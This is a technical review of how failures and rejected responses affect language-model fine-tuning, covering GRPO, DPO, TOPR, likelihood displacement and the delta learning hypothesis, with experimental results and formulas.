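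When a model has already mastered a problem, training on small samples of its successes can reduce the variety of its solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem in two ways, each with probability 0.5, and never fails. Training on failures doesn't change the model, because it has no failures to train on. Training on successes raises the probability of whichever solution the model happens to sample, and one step of size 1 takes that probability to 0.73. The model is then more likely to sample the same solution again. The updates cancel on average, but a typical update is smaller when one solution dominates, so a model that drifts toward one solution tends to stay there. GRPO avoids this drift because it doesn't train on groups in which every answer is right.

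Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that training on failures stops changing the model once it has corrected its mistakes. Their gradient analysis differs slightly from the one above because they differentiate the probability rather than its logarithm, which multiplies every change by $\pi_y$ and makes penalties on rare tokens look almost harmless. But their training code uses the ratio of the new probability to the old one, whose gradient at the start of a batch equals that of the log-probability.

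How much training on failures helps depends heavily on the probabilities the model already assigns. If D were the only right token in the example, lowering the probability of A would raise D only from 0.05 to 0.06, while the wrong tokens B and C would gain about 0.14 between them. A single sampled success would help much more, since raising D once would take it to 0.17. Training on failures can therefore make a capable model more reliable, but it is a slow way to find an answer the model rarely gives.

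An experiment with Qwen3-4B fits this account. The model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length and solves 94.5 percent of MATH problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on failures alone raised its score to 94.0 percent and GRPO raised it to 93.9, so both methods brought out an ability the model already had. Training on successes alone didn't improve the model, and it clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues think imitation reinforced the model's usual way of answering with thinking mode off.

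Performance also declined when training on failures alone continued for hundreds of steps. Including right answers at a tenth of their normal weight prevented this decline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on this mixture solved 76.6 percent of MATH problems with one attempt and 96.7 percent with 256. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* controls the decline without using right answers, by scaling each problem's penalty according to the share of its sampled answers that the verifier has not marked wrong. This method had a higher average pass@16 than the mixture. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concludes that training needs both kinds of sample, with successes sharpening correct patterns and failures promoting exploration. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their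 size, so failures alone may do less for models that start out weaker.

### How the chosen output can lose probability

Training on preference pairs can lower the probability of the preferred outputs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call one cause of this the *squeezing effect*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that lowering one label's probability always raises the probability of the most likely other label. The remaining labels tend to lose probability, especially if the model was already confident and the lowered label was already unlikely. The example with a token at 0.001 is a case of this effect.

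DPO on a fixed dataset often creates these conditions, because people or other models wrote the responses and the trained model would rarely produce them. Ren and Sutherland found that chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during DPO, as did all the similar responses they tracked. The lost probability went to the outputs that were already most likely, which may resemble neither response. They suggest this is why some models repeat phrases after DPO, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same link.

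DPO reduces the weight of a pair as the model separates its two responses, but it does so slowly. Every pair starts training with a weight of 0.5, however unlikely its rejected response already is, because the margin is relative to the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is still 0.27 after the chosen response has become 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same weakness in models that process both images and text, and attributes squeezing to "easy" rejected responses whose gradient DPO fails to suppress.

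Similar responses can cause trouble for a different reason. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for when the preference loss falls while the chosen responses become less likely on average. They trained three models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" became much more likely. In a less harmful case, Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, with most of the lost probability going to other spellings of the same word.

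They explain this by how the model computes logits. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers $h$, the *hidden state*, and each token $v$ has its own vector $W_v$. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training the model to prefer $y^+$ over $y^-$ moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, so whatever the two tokens' vectors have in common cancels out.

A small example shows how that can favor the opposite answer. Each word has one coordinate for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). The vector from "Never" to "No" is (0.5, −1). Adding this vector to the hidden state changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −0.5, −1.75 and +0.5. If the three words start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, adding the vector four times changes the probability of "No" to 0.25 and that of "Yes"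 to 0.75. The preference loss has improved because "Never" has almost disappeared, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states at every position. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and the rejected response. The score is

$$\langle s^+,s^-\rangle-\lVert s^+\rVert^2$$

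where the angle brackets denote the inner product and the other term is the squared length of $s^+$. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the chosen responses lost more probability in the groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other didn't predict the loss.

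The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to favor refusals. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

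Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses prevented the drop. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores, most of which paired a refusal with a harmful answer, raised refusals further. Removing the other pairs before training worked better here than adding the SFT term, probably because a preference between two acceptable refusals teaches the model little.

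### Tapering the push on failures

Le Roux and colleagues address the other weakness of negative weights, which is that the log-probability of a failed answer has no lower limit. Common safeguards limit how much the model learns. A penalty for moving away from the reference model slows training. PPO's clipping rule removes the incentive to lower the probability of an old failure once it is, say, 20 percent less likely than at the start. A large enough change to the baseline removes failures from the objective.

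Their method, *tapered off-policy REINFORCE* (TOPR), instead fades out each failure as it becomes rare. If $\mu$ is the model that generated the samples, and right and wrong answers score +1 and −1, the update direction is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\nabla\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

A failed answer's weight is its current probability divided by its probability when the trainer sampled it, capped at 1. The weight therefore starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 once the answer is a tenth as likely. Below the cap, the objective in effect penalizes the answer's probability instead of its logarithm. The first tenfold reduction achieves 90 percent of the possible gain from that answer, so making it even rarer can add only the remaining 10 percent. The cap prevents a failure that has become more likely from dominating the update.

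Right answers keep their full weight, as in ordinary SFT, so training can still recover a right answer whose probability was accidentally lowered by negative updates. Plain importance sampling weights both right and wrong answers by the probability ratio, which would be small for that answer, so it would barely raise the answer's probability again.

| Method on old samples | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
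|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE | 1 | −1 |
| Importance sampling | $\pi/\mu$ | $-\pi/\mu$ |
| Truncated importance sampling | $\min(\pi/\mu,1)$ | $-\min(\pi/\mu,1)$ |
| TOPR | 1 | $-\min(\pi/\mu,1)$ |

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B with 16 stored solutions to each GSM8K training problem. REINFORCE improved the model at first, but performance then collapsed and most of the model's final output was degenerate. PPO made little progress because most samples soon left its clipping range. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but substantially worse than TOPR. TOPR's extra gain came mainly from questions the model had rarely or never solved before.

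The model partly learned to present its answers properly. Of the four methods that included failures in the loss, only TOPR greatly reduced the number of solutions without a readable answer. In another test, the researchers trained a model to judge solutions. Its accuracy rose from 32.6 to 70.9 percent, while unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2 to 0.9 percent. Among readable verdicts, accuracy rose from about 50 to 72 percent, so the model also got better at judging.

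TOPR worked best when right answers had 10 to 20 percent of the total weight, and got markedly worse above 50 percent. A trainer can set this share through the baseline. If half the samples are right, scoring right answers +0.2 and wrong ones −1.8 gives the right answers 10 percent. The mixture that worked for Zhu and colleagues is close to this range. They cut the weight of right answers to a tenth, which gives right answers about 23 percent of the total for a model that is right three quarters of the time.

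Le Roux and colleagues also tried changing the data instead of the weights. They sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first right one, and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. They called this Anna Karenina sampling, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, on the idea that right solutions are alike and wrong ones differ. Over several rounds on GSM8K, it reached 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for random samples. It helped less in early rounds on MATH, when right solutions were still scarce. But keeping one right solution per problem also stops easy problems from dominating, which can improve filtered imitation too.

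### Which failures teach most, and when

A missing answer box and a subtle misuse of a theorem both count as failures, but avoiding them requires very different skills. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to make convincing mistakes. They reversed the usual reward in GRPO, so that the highest reward went to responses that had a wrong answer but the right format, and whose reasoning a reward model and a language-model judge rated highly. They then used DPO to train three other models already trained with reinforcement learning, using each model's own right answers as the chosen responses and the convincing mistakes as the rejected ones. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, including results with ordinary wrong samples as the rejected responses instead.

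| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary mistakes | Convincing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Convincing mistakes worked better for all three models, but they raised scores only about 0.2 to 0.6 points above what reinforcement learning had achieved. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03 percent, which doesn't match these figures. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 11.0 to 14.7 percent on AIME 2024 but fell from 39.9 to 36.4 percent on GPQA Diamond.

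The larger differences arose because training against ordinary mistakes did harm. It lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's GPQA score from 32.3 to 21.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. That suggests a problem with how the model presented its answers, as well as with its reasoning. Mislabeled failures were worse still. When Di and colleagues stopped requiring rejected answers to be wrong, DPO lowered an untrained model's average on the five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 27.0 percent.

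Hamdan and Yuret found in 2025 that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. This can be consistent with the finding that similar pairs cause likelihood displacement, because a correct proof and a nearly correct one differ in a step that decides the answer, while two refusals have no important difference. But a near miss also shares many good steps with the correct proof, and penalizing the whole text makes those steps less likely too. Step-level contrasts like those of Setlur and colleagues avoid much of this by cutting the text off at the mistake. Very unlikely failures carry the opposite risk, since penalizing them mainly raises the probability of the output that is already most likely.

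The value of a failure can also change during training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the final model's answers to new prompts and measured whether the positive and negative halves of the update at each earlier stage of training would each have made those answers more or less likely.

In DPO, the positive half had the larger effect on prompts like those in the training data. On a different set of prompts, the positive half moved the model toward its final answers early in training, and the negative half did so later. At each stage, the other half moved the model away from those answers, but removing it still lowered the share of comparisons that the model won.

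PPO and GRPO showed no such exchange. Updates from successes consistently pulled the model toward its final answers, while updates from failures pulled it away. Wang and colleagues interpret this as failures keeping exploration going. With unlimited fresh samples and right-or-wrong rewards, both kinds of update would have the same average direction, so the conflict shows how far practical training departs from those conditions. The measure is also limited because the final model's answers aren't necessarily the best ones it could have learned.

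Wang and colleagues used these patterns to adjust DPO and GRPO. Their version of DPO shifts weight from chosen to rejected responses during training. One version of GRPO penalizes failures more strongly as the model solves more groups completely, which is when its outputs are most at risk of losing variety. The adjusted methods beat the standard ones in every setting the researchers tested, with three runs each. The schedules add hyperparameters, and tuning these may account for part of the improvement.

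### Contrast at a few uncertain tokens

Most of the tokens in a failed solution are harmless, so it may be enough to train on a small share of them. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its version after reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, the two models ranked different next tokens first at only 1 to 4 percent of positions. The trained model's top token was almost always among the base model's top five. Where the two differed, the base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere, so reinforcement learning had mostly changed choices the base model was uncertain about.

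To test whether these few tokens explain the improvement, Akgül and colleagues let the base model write and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. The result necessarily matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, because both models always chose their most probable token, so replacing every disagreement reproduced the trained model's text. A more informative test substituted tokens only where the base model's entropy was high. It matched the trained model in one pair, came close in another, and recovered a substantial part of the gain in the other two.

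They then built a method, ReasonMaxxer, that needs no reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 20 solutions to each of 150 problems from the base model, and keep 50 problems with both right and wrong solutions.
2. Mark the tokens at which the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold.
3. Raise the marked tokens in right solutions and lower them in wrong ones, using GRPO's formula for the advantages.
4. At all other tokens, penalize any departure from the base model's probabilities.

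ReasonMaxxer trains a small set of added weights in one pass through these 1,000 solutions. The table compares its average score on six mathematics benchmarks with those of two public sets of models trained by reinforcement learning. The costs in parentheses are measured for ReasonMaxxer and estimated for the other models.

| Base model | Before training | GRPO (SimpleRL-Zoo) | PPO (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | ReasonMaxxer |
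|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 ($200) | 24.6 ($1,200) | 28.2 ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 41.0 ($600) | 48.5 ($6,300) | 47.2 ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 40.9 ($5,737) | 43.6 ($103,000) | 44.0 ($25) |

On these averages, training on contrasts at a few tokens does about as well as training that uses much more compute. Part of the gain may again come from finishing answers properly. ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen3-4B from 49.7 to 91.9 percent on GSM8K, but Chaudhry's reward for format alone brought a similar model to 93 percent. Some of the comparisons also look unreliable. A Qwen3-4B model trained by reinforcement learning solved 74.6 percent of MATH-500 but only 5.0 percent of AMC 2023, where its base model solved 21.6 percent. The low AMC score is probably due more to how the test read the model's answers than to its mathematical ability. The result also concerns problems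 that the base model already solves sometimes, where training only has to make good choices more consistent. Chaudhry's finding that GRPO didn't raise pass@64 is consistent with this.

Akgül and colleagues also measured how much the failures contributed. When they removed the wrong solutions and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on the marked tokens of the right ones, its score on MATH-500 rose from 29.8 to 39.8 percent. The full method reached 50.2 percent, so including the failures added about as much as imitation alone had. Both versions used the same pool of samples and the same rule for choosing tokens, which makes this closer to a controlled comparison than most, but it covers only one model and one benchmark. Removing the failures also makes the average update smaller, by about half on a problem that the model solves half the time. A higher learning rate or longer training might therefore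 have recovered some of the difference.

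## Experiments with preference pairs

For most requests to a language model, no program can mark an answer right or wrong. A person or a second model can only judge one summary or piece of advice to be better or worse than another. The basic experiment for finding out what rejected outputs add is to train two copies of a model on the same set of preference pairs, one by SFT on the chosen outputs alone and the other with DPO on the full pairs.

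In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues compared many such methods and found that sampling fresh outputs, or lowering the probability of rejected ones, generally works better than imitating a fixed set of outputs. The advantage was largest when the starting model rarely produced the best outputs. More recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the chosen outputs need to be good.

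### Chosen outputs worse than the model's own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and GPT-4-scored answers from many models. They removed the answers of every model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on competing answers. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, from an earlier generation. They trained two Llama models on the answers that were left. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

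| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models worse, as one would expect from copying weaker models. DPO used the same chosen answers and made both models slightly better.

The formula for DPO's optimum shows how this can happen. Suppose a mistake appears in 40 percent of chosen answers and 60 percent of rejected ones, and the model being trained starts out making it 30 percent of the time. Imitating the chosen answers would raise the model's rate to 40 percent. DPO's optimum at $\beta=1$ lowers it to 16 percent, because the mistake is less common among chosen answers than among rejected ones.

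In a second test, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The larger model's own answers were the chosen ones, so they could be no better than its usual output. SFT on these answers lowered its average from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. When they reversed the pairs, so that the smaller model's answers were chosen, the average fell to 63.2. The gain from DPO therefore came from which model's answers were preferred, though it was only 0.4 points.

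The effect was much larger in a test that used a countable property, the number of bold section headings. The prompts asked for these headings, and the researchers varied how many each training answer had.

| Training | Headings in chosen | Headings in rejected | Average headings afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
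| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

When the chosen and rejected answers both had three headings, the formula predicts no change, and the model hardly changed. When the chosen answers had three headings and the rejected ones had two, the model put nearly every word in bold, far beyond anything in its data. The formula doesn't predict this. No training answer had 81 headings, so the ratio of chosen to rejected probability for such an answer is undefined (zero divided by zero). The network must have generalized from "three is better than two" to "more is better".

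This result also limits where a theorem by Pan and colleagues applies. They prove that a step of DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the preference data don't include it. Their proof assumes that the score of each response can be adjusted separately. In a real network, responses share parameters, so training on a preference between two mediocre answers can change the probability of a better answer or an absurd one.

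### Matching a recipe built on stronger models

Geng and colleagues also tried the method at the scale of a real training recipe, that of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from models as large as 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answers with pairs from one small model (chosen) and the next-smaller model in its family (rejected), without a judge. The table gives averages on 11 benchmarks.

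| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu-3-8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs matched the original data. The 0.4-point difference means little because the 63.4 score is the best of five training runs with different random seeds. Pairs from the same two Qwen models also raised another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

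Some of the supervision was stronger than the averages indicate. Qwen 2.5 3B solves 63.1 percent of MATH problems, twice as many as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the chosen answers in mathematics were often better than Tülu's own. The GSM8K results with the 1.5B and 0.5B models are cleaner because both models are weaker than Tülu. They solve 66.2 and 39.2 percent of the problems, and training on their answers raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 79.8 percent.

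The researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models to test how much the gap between the two answers matters, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. DPO's results improved with the average gap until it reached about 0.55, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered only up to about the level of the model being trained. SFT helped only when a stronger model had written the answers, and the benefit grew with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. The model being trained, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already gone through SFT on strong data, which may have left it less to learn from further imitation.

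### Why a difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this result for logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. A direction $\theta^*$ defines a boundary, and the true label of $x$ depends on which side of it $x$ lies. A model is another direction, and its error rate is its angle to $\theta^*$ divided by 180 degrees, so a model that is right 80 percent of the time is 36 degrees from $\theta^*$.

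A student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ over those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. When the teachers agree on a label, the two halves of the update cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the update moves the student in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$, with both vectors scaled to length 1. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the three models' angles to $\theta^*$, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their unit vectors perpendicular to it, which are their errors. Training improves the student at first if

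$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle>0$$

The left-hand term is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are bad. The other term measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually small. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs work once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

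The improvement in this example can be tiny. If the three models' errors are perpendicular to each other, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2 percent. With further training it declines toward 57 percent, below both teachers, because the teachers' errors accumulate. The student can do much better, reaching 87 percent, if the weaker teacher makes the same kind of errors as the stronger one but more of them, because most of the errors then cancel in the difference. This may be a reason to pair models from one family, as Geng and colleagues did, although their theorem doesn't require it.

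### When the difference is mostly style

Two models from one family can also differ in ways unrelated to quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how visible such differences are. If a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

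$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, headings alone identify the chosen answer 75 percent of the time. Adding prompts doesn't make headings less predictive, because the same two models write every pair. With a pool of many models, a model that often uses headings is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the effect averages out unless better models also tend to use more headings.

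Curci and colleagues started with the preference data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They made a second version by regenerating the chosen answers with Qwen3-4B and the rejected ones with Qwen3-0.6B, then trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. All six improved on average with the original data. With the regenerated data, three got worse, and the other three stayed about the same or improved much less. The OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from its original data, but lost an average of 0.1 points across several datasets that each used a single pair of generators. Adding more generators, still with the larger model's answer as the chosen one, closed part of the gap with the original data for most models.

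These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who also used single pairs of models. In some of the pairs that Curci and colleagues tried, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, both models are much larger than most of the models being trained. Geng and colleagues saw harm in a similar case. Of their 21 datasets, only those that preferred the 72B model's answers to the 32B or 14B model's lowered Tülu's score, and both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training. They argue that making answers much better than the model's own less likely teaches it to avoid good behavior. But this can't explain the failures with Qwen3-0.6B, which is smaller than any of the trained models. Style is a more plausible cause there. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 against 777 tokens), so the model at least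 couldn't succeed just by writing more.

Labels based on model size are also less reliable for reasoning than for other tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked such labels against known answers for seven pairs of models. Only about a fifth of the answer pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. In those, the larger model was right 85 to 89 percent of the time on search tasks but only about 66 percent of the time on reasoning tasks, so the labels marked the wrong answer as better in about a third of these reasoning pairs. Training Qwen3-8B on answers from one pair of search models lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points.

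*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that reasoning models can learn from weak pairs. In its results, SFT on answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model lowered the trained model's performance, while SFT on answers from DeepSeek's R1 improved it. The paper concludes that training a model to prefer the 7B model's answers over a 3B model's is still useful.

The Allen Institute for AI built this idea into the training of the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025), a later family of open models. It took completions that no longer provided a useful signal on their own and paired them with even worse ones for DPO. *Olmo 3* describes this stage as a way to get gains beyond those that SFT can provide. According to Curci and colleagues, *Olmo 3* found that pairs labeled by model size and pairs labeled by a judge complement each other, with neither clearly better.

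### Better chosen answers or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues started from the same model as Geng and colleagues, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and had a reward model rank them from best to worst. They then varied either the preferred or the rejected answer in the pairs while keeping the other fixed. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for length. The other column shows the average of that score and the scores on four other benchmarks.

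| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| SFT on best, no rejected | 35.8 | 61.6 |

Improving the chosen answers from low quality to the best added 4.4 points to the average score, while replacing high-ranked rejected answers with the worst ones added 2.3. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones has no consistent effect. This fits their smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where the averages stayed between 56.1 and 56.6 regardless of the rejected answers. But on UltraFeedback, the worst rejected answers gave the best result on four of the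 five benchmarks.

In the same data, SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers scored 61.6 on average, and DPO with those answers as chosen and the worst ones as rejected scored 64.3. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 55.2 and 56.6. The rejected answers therefore added something, but on UltraFeedback imitation alone achieved almost three quarters of the total gain. The two methods used different learning rates, which may account for part of the gap.

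A further experiment tested the effect of the chosen answers' quality separately from that of the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers. Widening the average gap from 1.3 to 4.5 while keeping the chosen answers the same raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.8 points. Using better chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same raised it by 7 to 9 points.

The two groups largely agree about the size of the gap, since Geng and colleagues also found that widening it stops helping. They disagree about whether improving the chosen answers keeps helping once they are as good as the model's own. Pan and colleagues don't report the average score their reward model gave the starting model's own answers, so it isn't clear which of their quality levels were above that average. Even their low-ranked chosen answers raised the UltraFeedback average by 5.3 points. When Geng and colleagues trained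 the same starting model on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, it scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, about as high as with Pan and colleagues' best-ranked answers. The two groups generated their test answers with different settings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that training on a small model's answers limits a model to low scores.

Fresh samples also helped, which is consistent with Tajwar and colleagues' findings. Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their pairs with new ones, each containing the best of eight samples from the starting model. When the chosen answers were already good, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points. When the chosen answers were poorer, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7.

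### Code completion, where DPO failed

In one recent comparison, imitation did far better than DPO. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, trained small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 100,000 preference pairs to fill gaps in source code, as an editor's autocomplete does. The chosen output in each pair was the code a developer had written. For the rejected output, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series introduced a plausible error, such as a call to a method that doesn't exist.

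They also tested ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen output plus a term that raises the odds of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of gaps in a test set built around such errors that each model filled exactly as the developer had.

| Model size | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
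| 7 billion | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |

SFT and ORPO were also close on most of the eight other tests, while DPO usually did much worse. Imitation also hurt the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters. Its training examples were mostly one line long, and it learned to stop early. On a test with gaps of several lines, SFT lowered its score from 27.1 to 11.0 percent, and ORPO lowered it to 9.3.

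Most of the 7-billion-parameter DPO model's errors were in the code itself, although Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's failure mainly to models that keep writing past the end of the gap. When they checked for this by scoring only as many lines as the developer had written, the model's score rose only from 24.2 to 25.8 percent. Another possible cause is a poor choice of settings. Their paper lists a single learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$, and no separate settings for DPO. If they also used that rate for DPO, it was ten times the rate in Pan and colleagues' experiments and about seven times the highest that Geng and colleagues tried.

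They also suggest that SFT did so well because the data concentrate on difficult gaps. They measured difficulty by the share of three judge models that accepted a false completion when they weren't told it was false. With 5,000 training examples, accuracy was 32.7 percent for the easy group, 37.4 for the medium one and 37.7 for the hard one. Rejected outputs can thus help select examples for imitation. But all three scores are below the untrained model's 42.9 percent, and the main run with 100,000 examples didn't select by difficulty, so this explains little of SFT's success there.

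### How far the optimum formula reconciles the results

The table compares the studies that ran both SFT and DPO on the same chosen outputs. The last two columns give the change in each study's main score, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Pairs | $\beta$ | Source of rejected outputs | Chosen better than the model in training? | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, older models' answers (8B) | 5 or 10, per token | Other older models | No | −7.8 | +0.6 |
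| Geng and colleagues, the model's own answers | 5 or 10, per token | Smaller sibling | Equal | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Pan and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 0.1 | Many models | Probably | +7.1 | +9.7 |
| Pan and colleagues, Open Assistant 2 | 0.1 | People and other models | Unclear | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Erfanian and colleagues, 7B | Not reported | GPT-5 models altering the chosen code | Yes | +18.8 | −18.7 |

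SFT helps when the chosen outputs are better than the model's own and hurts when they are worse, as its optimum implies. DPO's optimum depends on the ratio between chosen and rejected outputs, so DPO can improve a model in the top two rows and in the two below them. The formula fits both groups' results so far.

The different values of $\beta$ can't explain the disagreement. Geng and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 5 but divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, so for two answers of 700 tokens, their value is equivalent to about 0.007 in the original loss. That is smaller than the 0.1 Pan and colleagues use, and both values would give extreme models if training reached the optimum. In the earlier example with bulleted lists, 0.1 was already low enough to put a list in practically every answer.

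Real training stops far short of this. For the 1.5B and 0.5B Qwen models' answers to GSM8K problems, the formula predicts that Tülu would reach 91 percent even at $\beta=1$, but it reached 79.8. Part of the shortfall arises because the formula describes a perfect fit to the training prompts, and the test problems were new. Both groups also used low learning rates and only one or two passes through the data. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a model's change better than its size.

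The formula also doesn't explain why improving the chosen answers helped more than making the rejected ones worse in Pan and colleagues' experiments, since it treats the two sides symmetrically. The worst of five answers may often be bad in ways the starting model already avoids. Making such an answer even less likely would change little in what the model writes, whereas a better chosen answer may contain something new to the model. This would also explain why widening the quality gap between the two answers eventually stops helping.

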